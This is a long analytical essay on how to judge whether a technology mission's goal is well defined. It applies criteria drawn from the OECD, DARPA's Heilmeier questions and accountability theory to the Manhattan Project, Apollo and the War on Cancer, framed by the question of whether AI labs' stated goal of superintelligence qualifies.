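# What makes a technology mission well defined, and does superintelligence qualify

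## What a technology mission is and how to judge its goal

A technology mission is a research and development program organized around a stated goal rather than a field of inquiry. The usual examples are American. The Manhattan Project aimed to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. Apollo aimed to put a man on the moon and bring him back safely by the end of the 1960s, a goal President John F. Kennedy set in 1961. Governments have started many such programs since. Some reached their goals, and others ended up doing something their founders had not asked for.

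The frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, now describe their work as the pursuit of a single technical goal, which is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though definitions differ, even among the labs. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work, though there is no agreed measure of how far.

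In July 1969 everyone could see whether Apollo had returned a man from the moon. Even people who refused to believe that the astronauts had gone knew what going would have meant. It is harder to say what would count as building superintelligence. If a system proved theorems beyond the reach of any mathematician but ran a business badly, two observers could agree on both facts and still disagree about whether it was superintelligent. That ambiguity is a problem for anyone who has to decide whether a program is finished, has failed or ought to stop, and for any contract or safety policy that depends on the undefined word.

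### Old missions and new ones

The word "mission" came into research policy from the armed forces and the space program. Larrue (2021) traces the idea in an OECD paper, *The design and implementation of mission-oriented innovation policies*. In 1967 the physicist Alvin Weinberg argued that large-scale research, like that on space and nuclear technology, should turn to problems such as pollution and energy. Twenty years later the economist Henry Ergas described mission-oriented policy as a search for the "radical innovations needed to achieve clearly set out goals of national importance" (quoted in Demos Helsinki's *Missions for Governance*, 2022). He also stressed that a few people chose a few technologies and a small number of organizations did the work.

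Governments have since wanted to use the same method on climate change and disease, and people regularly call for a new Manhattan Project or Apollo. Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012), in *Public R&D and social challenges*, thought these were the wrong models. Manhattan and Apollo each had to produce one technological capability, and each program ended once it had. The federal government provided all the money, and the agency that paid for the technology also used it, so nobody had to persuade a customer to adopt it.

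Climate change differs in all these respects. Many technologies have to improve over a long period. The firms and public bodies that decide whether to adopt them may have put little or nothing into the research. The new technologies must compete with older ones backed by powerful economic interests. Much of the investment has to be private.

A program can have some of these features without the others. American military research since 1945 resembles Manhattan in that the department that pays for a weapon normally also uses it, but the research has no single goal. The department funds work on weapons already in service, weapons that may one day be possible, and much of the underlying science. Foray and colleagues use this contrast to argue that newer programs need steady long-run support. They did not test whether Manhattan and Apollo succeeded because they had one user or one goal.

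### What the OECD asks of a mission

The OECD has done the most to turn the newer idea into criteria. Larrue defines a mission-oriented innovation policy as a co-ordinated package of measures that uses science, technology and innovation to meet "well-defined objectives related to a societal challenge, in a defined timeframe". The definition comes with twelve expected features, including specific goals with a timeline and milestones, indicators fixed at the outset so that others can evaluate the results, and enough flexibility to revise targets. The rest mostly concern legitimacy, funding and getting ministries to work together.

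The OECD's later *Framing missions to set them on the right course* includes a "litmus test" for officials considering a mission. They ask whether the problem is complex enough to need one, whether it has political and other support, whether they can state a proper objective, and whether they have the money and powers to pursue it. A proper objective is specific, bold yet realistic, measurable and time-bound. "Measurable" here means that officials must be able to determine if and when they have reached the objective.

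Larrue found about forty initiatives worldwide that came close enough to the definition of a mission to be worth studying. None fitted it fully, and few had clear, measurable objectives with deadlines. The OECD examined missions to reach net-zero carbon emissions and found that fewer than 40 percent had concrete and measurable targets.

Calling a project a mission is therefore weak evidence that it is one. Anyone can use the label, and by September 2025 the OECD was counting 241 active missions. The OECD's *Forging New Frontiers in Mission‑Oriented Innovation Policies* warns of "mission-washing", which means attaching the word to projects that lack the core features of a mission to benefit from its popularity. Similarly, scientists and policy experts at an event that informed the Federation of American Scientists' *The Science of Moonshots* called the word "moonshot" tired and overhyped,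 and the federation concluded that it had become a marketing term for ambitious science.

The OECD's criteria are meant for complex social problems, so they need some care when the goal is to build a machine. The organization suggests that a single new technology, such as a better fuel cell, may belong in a "high-risk, high-reward" research program instead. Larrue likewise excludes research programs that have no formal link to market launch. Apollo barely fits this newer usage if it is applied strictly. The simpler definition, a program with a stated goal, works better for comparing Apollo with an AI lab.

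People who run missions have also grown less fond of precise targets. Some told the OECD that defining one can take a lot of time. Deciding what counts as a "net zero city", for instance, led to long debates, and an agreed plan with imperfect targets was often enough to get people working. Austrian officials concluded that, at least early on, being able to adapt a plan mattered more than setting bold targets. This objection is fair when dozens of partners must first agree to work together, but much weaker when one organization says it already knows what it is building.

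Goals can change for good reasons. Drift occurs when what a program works toward changes without an open decision by the people entitled to change it. A public review that rewrites the goal is not drift. The OECD describes one common way drift happens. New partners bring their own objectives, and the scope widens to fit them until the mission is, in one manager's words, "covering everything and impacting nothing".

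### Six questions to ask of a goal

Research managers have had a checklist for new projects since the 1970s. George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA, the American military's agency for high-risk research, from 1975 to 1977, drew up eight questions that the agency still puts to every proposed program. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* runs roughly as follows:

- What are you trying to do, in words free of jargon?
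- How do people do it today, and what are the limits of current practice?
- What is new in your approach, and why do you think it will succeed?
- Who cares, and what difference will success make?
- What are the risks?
- How much will it cost?
- How long will it take?
- What are the mid-term and final "exams" to check for success?

These are good questions for deciding whether to fund a proposal. But they do not cover who marks the exam or what must happen after a pass or a fail, and both matter a good deal once funding begins.

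The six questions below fill that gap. They are a synthesis, and no author lists them together.

1. Is there an end test, an observation by which an outsider could tell that the program has reached its goal? Mazzucato (2018), in *Mission-Oriented Research & Innovation in the European Union*, a report that the economist Mariana Mazzucato wrote for the European Commission, suggests this one. A target can be binary, like the moon landing and safe return, or it can be a quantity, like a given percentage cut in emissions from a known baseline. Either way it must be possible to say definitively whether the mission has succeeded. Mazzucato then softens the rule by allowing that a mission which misses its goal might still count as a partial success if it produces useful spillovers. That is reasonable as a judgment on the spending. As a test of the goal it would let almost any large program pass,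 so spillovers need a separate account.

2. Is there a stopping rule, which lays down what the program must do once it has reached the goal, missed it or found it to be unsafe? Foray and colleagues supply the first case, since Manhattan and Apollo ended on success. Mazzucato supplies the second. If the indicators keep showing that the objective is out of reach, ending the mission should be conceivable, and funders should release money in stages as the program meets its milestones. The third case matters more for AI than for the programs these authors mainly had in view. A rule of this sort is easiest to write early. Large defense programs, as Foray and colleagues note, create strong political constituencies for continued spending.

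3. Did anyone know a technical route at the start? The question comes from three rules for technological fixes that Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson (the same Nelson) published in *Nature* in 2008. According to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, one rule is that research does most for a social problem when it improves a standardized technical core that already exists. Vaccination has had such a core for more than two centuries. The teaching of reading has none, and a century of effort has produced no compelling evidence that the methods have got better. Where the rules fail, Sarewitz and Nelson want sponsors to describe the work as fundamental research, with a long horizon and a significant chance of failure.

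4. Who will use the result? This is the contrast that Foray and colleagues draw between an agency that builds for itself and a program whose results many other parties must choose to adopt. A sponsor that is also the user finds out quickly whether the thing works. Outside users can pull a program toward their own wants, and Foray and colleagues give American agricultural research as a case of "capture" by powerful user groups.

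5. Is there an outside judge, a person or body independent of those doing the work, that decides whether they have met the goal? The idea comes from the study of accountability, and in particular from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Prize competitions come close to the pure form, because the organizers decide who has won and the contestants do not. Even so, the organizers of a prize for highly fuel-efficient cars, the Progressive Insurance Automotive X Prize, revised their winning criteria several times. Having a judge does not spare anyone the work of writing the test.

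6. Are there written constraints, limits of safety, cost or date that form part of the goal itself? Apollo again suggests the question, in Mazzucato's telling. The safe return and the deadline were both in the goal as Kennedy stated it, so a program that landed a man and could not bring him home would have failed on its own terms. A safety policy that sits beside a goal is weaker. Managers can loosen the policy and still say that they are pursuing the same goal.

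The six answers do not add up to a score, and a program could do well on all of them and still be a bad idea. The third question differs from the rest because careful drafting cannot create a technical route where none exists.

### Vague, ambitious and uncertain

Arguments about grand technical goals often confuse vagueness, ambition and uncertainty about the route. A goal is vague if informed people could disagree about whether the same result meets it. It is ambitious if reaching it would take far more than anyone has yet managed. The route is uncertain if nobody can say which methods will achieve the goal.

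Apollo had an extremely ambitious but precise goal, and the route to it was fairly clear. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a man had already orbited the Earth when Kennedy announced the goal, so what remained was hard but far from impossible. The Human Genome Project, which set out to sequence human DNA, had a clear goal, but many researchers criticized it for starting without the technology to meet it. The project first had to fund better sequencing methods. The federation says the Human Brain Project, a European program to simulate the brain on a computer, also began with a clear goal but no clear way to reach it. The technology it needed did not arrive, and the project closed in 2023 without the simulation, after ten years and €1 billion. Its goal was arguably less clear than the federation suggests, since a simulation can be more or less detailed and somebody has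 to decide how much detail is enough.

A vague goal can also seem ambitious. According to the OECD, calls for bold missions lead officials to confuse ambition with comprehensiveness and set goals too broad to manage. A narrower goal may be just as hard to reach and is much easier to check.

The distinction between route and goal affects which arguments about superintelligence are relevant. A lab can answer the objection that nobody knows how to build it by making progress, because that objection is about the route. Progress alone does not answer the objection that nobody can say what superintelligence is, which is about the goal. A lab might reply that the meaning will become more precise as the systems improve, much as mission managers say their targets do. That may be true, but someone would still have to write down the more precise definition, and it would matter a great deal whether that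 person worked for the lab.

### Accountability

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organization, has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a parliament, a court or an audit office, can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences. People often use the word more loosely, to mean openness or good conduct, but this narrower definition allows an observer to check whether accountability exists in a given case.

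The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. Audit offices, for example, usually cannot enforce their findings and rely on parliaments to do so. Some scholars drop the requirement of consequences and consider reporting, justification and debate enough. Bovens keeps it, arguing that the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from providing information without commitment. By the same reasoning, transparency alone does not count as accountability, because publishing something does not guarantee that any particular body will scrutinize it.

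Bovens was writing about European public institutions, so applying the definition to a private company extends it slightly. The actor's obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit, so the definition can cover a company that binds itself. Under this definition, safety accountability is a duty to explain safety decisions to someone who can judge them and impose consequences. A frontier lab that publishes a safety report has been transparent. It is also accountable for the report if an identifiable body can question the lab and impose consequences based on its answers.

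Such a body need not be the outside judge of the fifth question. A panel might have the power to decide whether a lab has built AGI but not whether the lab did so carefully. The second judgment depends on the first when a safety duty begins at a named point. If a lab promises to take some precaution before it builds superintelligence, no forum can find that the lab acted too late until someone has settled what counts as building it.

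## The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The Manhattan Project and Apollo are poor models for broad social problems, but each set out to make one difficult thing work, and the frontier labs describe their own task the same way. Apollo's goal is easier to examine because Kennedy stated it publicly in one sentence.

### Kennedy's sentence

On May 25, 1961, Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country, "before this decade is out", to "landing a man on the moon and returning him safely to the earth". This goal included a test of completion (landing and return), a deadline, and an explicit constraint ("safely"). NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon* reproduces the speech.

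Kennedy had political reasons for wanting a goal of this kind. Six weeks earlier, the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had become the first person in space, and an American-backed invasion of Cuba had failed a few days after that. Kennedy wanted a project that the United States had a good chance of completing before the Soviet Union, and his advisers thought a moon landing qualified. The larger aim in the speech was to win a worldwide battle "between freedom and tyranny". That battle had no identifiable end date, so the landing served as a substitute that people could watch happen.

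Some parts of the goal were much more exact than others. Kennedy estimated that the whole space package would cost $531 million in the first year and another seven to nine billion dollars over the next five, but he set no ceiling. He asked for money for unmanned probes partly to protect the life of the first man to make the trip, but did not say how much risk to him would be acceptable. He told Congress that if the country meant to go only halfway "it would be better not to go at all". This warning gave Congress a clear chance to refuse at the start, but it included no guidance on what to do after a landing.

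Apollo also had more than one official goal. Deborah Stine lists five in the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), including "preeminence in space" and the scientific exploration of the moon. Only the landing had a test of success and a deadline. Stine still calls Apollo's goal clear and singular, which fairly describes how NASA's managers treated it when choosing between designs.

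### How NASA chose a route

At the start of 1962 NASA had still not decided how to get to the moon. It had three main options:

- In direct flight, an enormous new rocket called Nova would send up one large spacecraft, which would land on the moon and fly home.
- In Earth-orbit rendezvous, two smaller Saturn rockets would launch separately, and the crew would set off for the moon after their payloads had met in orbit around the Earth.
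- In lunar-orbit rendezvous, one Saturn would carry a main ship and a small lander. The lander would go down to the surface and then rejoin the main ship in orbit around the moon.

The deadline counted against Nova early, because NASA's rocket engineers did not think they could build it within the decade. The choice between the other two was harder. *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history copied on the Apollo Explorer website, describes a long dispute between two NASA centers. The Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston wanted lunar-orbit rendezvous. The Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, which developed the rockets, wanted Earth-orbit rendezvous and stood to lose a good deal of work if Houston won.

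On June 7, 1962, Marshall's engineers spent six hours presenting the case for their method. Their director, Wernher von Braun, then endorsed the alternative, lunar-orbit rendezvous. He said that every option was feasible with enough time and money, but that lunar-orbit rendezvous offered "the highest confidence factor of successful accomplishment within this decade". NASA headquarters estimated that it would cost $9.2 billion, against $10.6 billion for the alternatives, and would allow a landing six to eight months sooner. Apollo Explorer dates the public announcement of the choice to July 11.

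Bargaining also helped. A few weeks before von Braun's speech, Joseph Shea, who ran the comparison for headquarters, had suggested that Marshall might work on a lunar base and a roving vehicle. Still, the deadline gave rival engineers a common standard for comparing the options. If the goal had been "preeminence in space", they would have had reason to keep arguing, since von Braun said all the options could work.

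The word "safely" did not provide the same kind of measure. Earlier that spring, a senior NASA official had told Congress that lunar-orbit rendezvous seemed too hazardous because the crew would die out of reach of help if the lander failed to meet the main ship. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, found a table in NASA's papers that gave the method a higher probability of disaster than the alternatives. Shea replied that the figures contained an error and that the risks were about equal. The dispute lasted months, and Wiesner and NASA's head, James Webb, once argued in front of Kennedy and reporters.

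Webb told Wiesner that he saw value in independent judgment but that an operating agency could not submit its decisions to it. In late October Webb invited Wiesner to take any serious objection to the president. Kennedy was occupied with the Cuban missile crisis, and Wiesner dropped the matter. Apollo Explorer's account suggests that Kennedy would almost certainly have backed Webb anyway. So NASA decided for itself how much risk to accept. All six crews that landed came home, which vindicates the design but does not show who estimated the odds better.

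### The fire of 1967

On January 27, 1967, a fire killed three astronauts, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee, during a rehearsal on the launch pad. Their sealed Apollo cabin held a lot of combustible material and was filled with pure oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure. The inner hatch opened inward, and once the fire had raised the pressure, they could not open it.

According to the Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*, the test conditions were "extremely hazardous", yet none of the organizations responsible had identified the test as hazardous. No fire, rescue or medical team was standing by. NASA and its contractor had a procedure requiring designated staff to complete and sign a list of constraints before the test began, which might have prompted somebody to check the conditions. The staff did not sign the list and went ahead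 on an oral agreement. NASA had also issued 209 pages of revised test procedures the evening before and four more that morning. The board concluded that these late changes did not contribute to the accident, though they left staff too little time to learn the procedure.

Neither the board nor the Senate directly blamed the deadline for the fire. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) attributed the failure to "overconfidence and complacency" after years of successful tests and flights in pure oxygen. The closest thing to an admission about the schedule is a footnote quoting Webb's testimony from November 1967, a little over nine months after the fire. Webb said that the redesigned capsule drew partly on knowledge that NASA already had when the fire broke out, but could not have used "without major change in the whole schedule". His example of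 the improvements was the removal of combustible material. His testimony suggests that the schedule had kept some known safety improvements out of the spacecraft, though it does not prove that the deadline caused the deaths.

The senators thought a target date essential to managing so large a program, but said that safety must come first "even at the expense of target dates". Two members, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, went further in a separate statement, writing that NASA must under no circumstances treat 1969 as immutable and that a landing in the next decade would be no disaster if the delay made it safer. In effect they ranked safety above the deadline, two limits that Kennedy's sentence had left unranked.

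Congress was Apollo's nearest equivalent to a forum in Bovens's sense, and the inquiry showed how little it had known. In late 1965 a NASA team under General Samuel Phillips wrote a severe critique of North American Aviation, the company that built the capsule. NASA did not tell the committee. When Senator Walter Mondale asked about the critique a month after the fire, officials said they knew of no such report, and Congress eventually got it from an unofficial source. NASA maintained that the problems Phillips found had nothing to do with the fire. Brooke and Percy did not claim otherwise, but noted that the capsule had been on the production line during the team's inspection.

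The Review Board was also not very independent. Six of its eight members came from NASA, and the other two came from the Air Force and the Bureau of Mines. Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, another NASA history, records complaints in Congress that the board included no investigators from outside government. The Senate committee still judged the board's work thorough and objective, citing its harsh findings about NASA.

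After the deaths, NASA set up a flight safety office separate from the managers who ran the flights, and Congress ordered the creation of an outside safety panel. NASA also delayed the first crewed flight by about a year and a half. The goal had included the word "safely" since 1961, but enforcing it required people with the authority to delay a test.

The constraint was also narrow. Read literally, it applied only to a man who had landed on the moon, so Apollo still met its goal as written even though three astronauts died on the ground. The hatch design shows a similar bias toward the flight itself. NASA had considered a quick-opening hatch but rejected it because an accidental opening in space could kill the crew.

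### NASA after the landing

About two weeks after the first landing, NASA proposed an expedition to Mars that would leave on November 12, 1981. President Richard Nixon turned it down. In *Statement About the Future of the United States Space Program*, Nixon (1970) said that his administration had inherited "no clear, comprehensive plans" for the period after the first landing. He wanted space to become "a normal and regular part of our national life" and compete for money with other government programs. Nixon listed six objectives, among them cheaper launches and more international cooperation. None had a deadline like Kennedy's, and the statement said only that the country would "eventually" send people to Mars.

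After the first Moon landing, NASA landed five more crews, the last in December 1972, but cancelled other planned missions for lack of money and political interest. It is therefore only roughly true that Apollo ended when it succeeded. Kennedy's goal included no rule for when to stop the program, and Nixon's decisions and the budget later determined when it ended.

In January 1972 Nixon approved the space shuttle. Logsdon (2014), in *Lessons from the Past*, argues that this allowed Nixon to keep astronauts flying without deciding what the flights were for. George Low, a senior NASA official, had made the same case for the shuttle in 1970, saying it would permit a continuing program "without a commitment to a major new manned mission goal". NASA's share of federal spending outside defense and the mandatory programs fell from 19 percent in 1966 to about 6 percent by mid-1973, but the agency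 did not scale back its ambitions to match.

The consequences lasted for decades. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 and killed its crew, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that for thirty years NASA had lacked any national mandate that gave it a compelling reason to send people into space. The board thought this had left the agency "straining to do too much with too little". It named the lack of an agreed national vision among the organizational causes of the accident, along with schedule pressure and tight resources, in a passage reprinted in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*. Logsdon was a member of the board, so his account and the board's are not independent.

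Nixon's decision was not drift by the stricter definition, since he had the authority to make it and announced it openly. Logsdon, though critical, allows that Nixon may have read public opinion correctly. NASA's trouble in these years, which people often describe as drift, was that its organization had been built for one goal and there was no agreement on another.

### The bomb and its purpose

The Manhattan Project's technical goal, to build an atomic bomb, was as clear as Apollo's. Physicists knew by 1939 that splitting uranium nuclei could release enormous energy. They were much less sure how to produce enough material for a weapon, so the Army built both uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee and plutonium plants at Hanford, Washington. In July 1945 a plutonium bomb exploded in a test in New Mexico, and the people there could tell that it had worked without needing a definition of success.

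The reason for building the bomb was less stable. Scientists had urged the government to speed up atomic research because they feared Germany would get a bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came with the British team, had joined the project for that reason. The biography *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him recalling that he learned toward the end of 1944 that the Germans had given up their project long before. He decided his presence was "no longer justified", resigned and went back to England.

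A catalog entry for an interview with Rotblat at Digital Commonwealth, an online archive, gives a slightly different account, in which he left after concluding that the bomb would not be ready before the war in Europe ended. It adds that American authorities nearly blocked his departure and told him not to discuss his reasons. According to The Independent, he had also overheard an American general say that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat published his own account, *Leaving the bomb project*, in 1985, four decades after the events, so one remembered remark is weak evidence of government policy. His departure is not in doubt, and Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed.

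Other scientists stayed and objected from inside the project. In June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered, a committee of project scientists in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the government the Franck Report. They argued against a surprise atomic attack on Japan, warned that it would help start an arms race, and proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. A panel of four leading project scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, told the government that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. President Harry Truman ordered the bomb's use against Japan in August.

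Whether the project drifted depends on whose original purpose one considers. Rotblat's was to deter Hitler, and the work continued after that purpose had gone. President Franklin Roosevelt's purpose may have been wider from the start, since he gave tentative approval in January 1942, when the United States was already at war with both Japan and Germany. The technical goal was to build a bomb, with no enemy specified. The engineers could therefore continue the same task after the main argument for it had collapsed, without anyone having to reconsider whether to build the bomb.

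Very few people could have reopened the decision to build the bomb. Roosevelt could have stopped the work, and so could Truman after him. Congress controlled the money but did not know what it was funding. When members inquired, the Secretary of War discouraged them from asking questions or visiting the sites. In February 1944, according to the project's head, General Leslie Groves, and other sources that the Congressional Research Service cites, congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank check while remaining "completely in the dark". A scientist could resign, as Rotblat did, but could not explain why. Secrecy had an obvious military justification, but it also prevented public debate about whether the bomb was still necessary.

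### The six questions

| Question | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| End test | A nuclear explosion | A man on the moon and back alive |
| Stopping rule | None in the goal. The project closed in 1946, and a civilian commission took over atomic work | None in the goal. Flights continued until 1972 |
| Known route at the start | The physics was known, but large-scale production was uncertain | Orbital flight had been done, but NASA chose the landing method a year later |
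| User | The American government, at war | The American government, in a contest for prestige |
| Outside judge | Hardly needed for the explosion, and absent on whether to continue | Anyone watching could judge the landing. NASA largely judged its own safety until the fire |
| Written constraints | None in the goal | A date and a safe return, but no limit on cost |

Both programs do well on having a clear end test and a clear user, but badly on having a stopping rule. Neither much needed an outside judge to decide whether it had succeeded, because the result was obvious. An independent judge would still have had a lot to assess about safety and purpose.

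The clear goals' contribution to success is harder to judge because both programs also had a great deal of money. In 2008 dollars, the Manhattan Project cost about $22 billion and Apollo about $98 billion. At their peaks, they accounted for 1 percent and 2.2 percent of federal spending. (Logsdon's figure of nearly 4.4 percent for 1966 covers all of NASA.) The original estimate for the Manhattan Project was $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but the final cost was $2.2 billion by 1946, both in dollars of the time.

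Stine compares these projects with the federal energy research programs that followed the 1973 oil embargo. President Jimmy Carter called the energy effort "the moral equivalent of war". From 1975 to 1980 the programs received about $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars, the same as Apollo's annual average, and by 2008 they had cost a total of $118 billion. Observers have generally thought them less successful. Stine points out that they had at least three goals, which sometimes conflicted: a diversity of energy sources, commercial viability and protection of the environment. A synthetic fuel could reduce dependence on imported oil and still be too dirty or too expensive.

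So money on Apollo's scale was not enough by itself. But the energy programs also differed from the older ones in other ways. Private buyers had to want the results, whereas the government was its own customer for the bomb and the moon rocket. Oil prices fell sharply in the 1980s, which removed much of the reason to buy alternatives. Even at its peak, energy research took a quarter of the share of national income that each of the older programs had taken. With three programs and this many differences, the comparison fits the view that a single clear goal helps, but cannot show how much.

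The strongest evidence that Apollo's goal was useful is the choice of lunar-orbit rendezvous, because the participants themselves cited the deadline as a reason for it. However, the goal left NASA to decide what "safely" required. The technical goal at Los Alamos was equally clear, and work toward it continued even after the reason that had brought Rotblat there no longer applied.

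## The War on Cancer

The moon landing gave campaigners for other causes an example to cite. Mary Lasker, a philanthropist who had long lobbied for medical research, began calling for "a moonshot for cancer" (Michigan Public, 2021). She got much of what she wanted on December 23, 1971, when President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act. The Act expanded the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the government's main funder of cancer research, and let its director send a budget directly to the White House. People now call the resulting program the War on Cancer, but according to the Nixon Library's *War on Cancer* (2023), neither the Act nor the administration used that name.

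### What Congress and the president promised

The plan came from a panel of consultants to the Senate. Lasker largely decided who sat on it, and Benno Schmidt, an investment banker, chaired it. In its December 1970 report, the panel called for a new agency, independent of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose legal mission would be "the conquest of cancer at the earliest possible time" (Rettig, *Cancer Crusade*, 1977). It also wanted NCI's budget to rise from $230 million a year to at least $800 million by 1976.

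The "conquest" of cancer was open to interpretation. Cancer has nearly a hundred varieties, by Rettig's count, and conquering it might mean preventing most cases or curing most patients, two goals that require different research.

In his *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program* (1971), Nixon asked for a "cancer cure program" whose managers would have the cure of cancer as their "one goal". He did not promise a date, and warned that medical research was unpredictable and the wait might be long. In his remarks at the signing ceremony, reproduced in the Cancer History Project's *Speeches, footage, and dispatches from Dec. 23, 1971*, he again described the conquest of cancer as an attempt to find a cure, but said he did not want to raise false hopes.

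Campaigners were less careful. Sidney Farber, a former president of the American Cancer Society, said, "We are so close to a cure for cancer." The most optimistic supporters promised a cure by the country's bicentennial in 1976, according to The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective* (2021).

The stated purpose of the National Cancer Act of 1971 was to give NCI and NIH more authority "in order to advance the national effort against cancer". Congress included neither a cure nor a date in that statement, so any program that made some progress could satisfy it indefinitely.

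Congress set up two bodies to monitor the program, but neither had a test for deciding when it was finished. The three-member President's Cancer Panel had to meet at least twelve times a year and evaluate the program's efficacy annually. A larger advisory board had to report each year on progress toward the program's "objectives". The president chose the panel's members, and Nixon put Schmidt, who had led the program's design, in charge of evaluating it as the panel's first chairman. The panel had to tell the president at once about any delay, which suggests that Congress worried more about the program going too slowly than about when it should end.

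### Whether the science was ready

In January 1971 Nixon told Congress that cancer deserved a "concentrated effort" like those that had produced the atomic bomb and the moon landing. In May he credited those two achievements partly to the country's "capacities for efficient management". Farber thought all that was missing for a cure was the will, money and planning that had gone into the moon landing, which would make the remaining problem largely organizational.

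Many scientists disagreed. In a reply quoted in the National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars*, Sol Spiegelman, director of Columbia University's Institute of Cancer Research, compared an all-out search for a cure to attempting a moon landing without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. In 1975 Charles Edwards, a physician and senior federal health official, wrote that the program rested on the "politically attractive, but scientifically dubious premise" that enough spending could conquer a disease as it had conquered the surface of the moon.

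NIH and most biomedical scientists had opposed the legislation. They disagreed with its supporters about how to run research, which was an old dispute. In 1945 a committee of medical advisers to the government had described two methods, a coordinated attack on one disease and independent study of how the body works. Both had produced results during the war. Coordinated research had yielded new antimalarial drugs, and penicillin had come from fundamental research. The committee still favored independent study because "discovery cannot be achieved by directive".

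Schmidt later said that the critics had misread him. In 1995 he recalled that nobody had known what cancer was and that the country "clearly needed fundamental basic research" before it could hope for cures. The quotation appears in *Mission Possible?*, published by Memorial Sloan Kettering, the cancer hospital on whose board he sat. Such recollections tend to be flattering, but the panel's 1970 report supports him, since it called for ample provision for fundamental research. Congress rejected the separate agency and kept NCI inside NIH.

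The hospital's president, Craig Thompson, draws a more exact contrast with Apollo. NASA already had the physics it needed, so its task was mainly engineering, but cancer researchers lacked the equivalent biology. The program therefore began without a known route or an agreed end test. Its disappointments are hard to blame on the vague goal alone, because even a perfect definition of a cure would not have brought one any closer in 1971.

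### Three measures and three verdicts

In 1986 two biostatisticians tried to settle whether the program was working. Bailar and Smith (1986), in *Progress Against Cancer?*, compared several measures:

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from cancer | 1962–1982 | Up 56 percent, from 278,562 to 433,795 |
| Deaths per 100,000 people | 1962–1982 | Up 25 percent |
| The same, adjusted for age | 1962–1982 | Up 8.7 percent |
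| New cases per 100,000, adjusted for age | 1973–1981 | Up 8.5 percent |
| Five-year survival relative to the general population | Diagnosed 1973–1978 | Up from 46.8 to 49.2 percent |

The last two rows cover only white Americans. To adjust a death rate for age, statisticians average the rates for each age group, weighting each by that group's share of one fixed population. The adjusted rate therefore does not rise merely because the country has more old people.

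Bailar and Smith thought that the choice among these measures could make the results look like anything from overwhelming success to disaster. NCI emphasized survival, which was improving, while Bailar and Smith preferred age-adjusted mortality, which was getting worse.

They distrusted survival rates because better detection can raise them without saving anybody. Suppose doctors diagnose 100 people with cancer and 40 are alive five years later. A new screening test then finds another 50 people with tumors that would never have caused harm. Incidence, the number of new cases, rises by half. Five-year survival rises from 40 percent to 60 percent, because 90 of 150 patients are now alive, but the number of deaths is still 60.

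Something like this seems to have happened in practice. Reported breast cancer cases peaked in 1974, when the wives of the president and vice president disclosed that they had the disease and many more women went for screening. There was no corresponding change in deaths. In randomized trials of lung cancer screening, doctors found more tumors, and found them earlier, in the screened group than in the control group. The screened patients survived longer after diagnosis, but overall mortality hardly differed between the groups.

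Deaths are harder to miscount, but mortality trends also depend on which cancers are included. Cancer mortality had risen 8 percent since 1950, but without lung cancer, most of which came from smoking, it had fallen 13 percent. Leaving out stomach and cervical cancer too, because their rates had dropped for reasons that had little to do with treatment, left a change of less than 1 percent. Bailar and Smith concluded that 35 years of effort focused on treatment "must be judged a qualified failure" and wanted more research on prevention.

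Their article drew angry letters. NCI's director, Vincent DeVita, and David Korn of Stanford pointed out that many deaths in 1982 reflected diagnosis and treatment from 1972 to 1975, when the expanded program had barely started. This was a strong objection to judging the 1971 Act by the article, especially since the article's figures began in 1950. Deborah del Junco and John Annegers, of the University of Texas, showed that the average combined opposite trends. With lung, stomach and cervical cancer excluded, death rates had fallen since 1950 in every age group under 65 and risen in every older group.

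In *Cancer Undefeated*, Bailar and Gornik (1997) partly answered DeVita's objection by repeating the analysis with twelve more years of data, starting in 1970. Age-adjusted mortality was 6.0 percent higher in 1994 than in 1970. It had peaked in 1991 and then fallen by 1.0 percent, a decline they attributed mostly to less smoking and earlier detection. Reported prostate cancer had doubled between 1974 and 1990 as a new blood test spread, again with no visible effect on deaths.

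They also credited treatment for progress against the main childhood cancers, whose death rates had fallen by about half since the 1970s. But only 1,699 of the 529,904 Americans who died of cancer in 1993 were under 15, so even a complete cure for childhood cancer would barely have changed the national figure.

Even the size of the recent fall was disputed. The National Cancer Institute (1997) responded that it had calculated a drop of 2.6 percent. The fixed population used for the age adjustment may partly explain the difference. Bailar and Gornik used the 1990 population, while officials had published rates based on the 1940 and 1970 populations. Those were younger, so they gave more weight to the age groups in which mortality was falling.

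The case that treatment had disappointed was stronger than the case for prevention as the alternative. Bailar and Gornik admitted that prevention research was not guaranteed to succeed. When The Cancer Letter asked Bailar to justify a suggestion that two-thirds of NCI's budget should go to prevention, he called the fraction a "rubber number".

### Two deadlines

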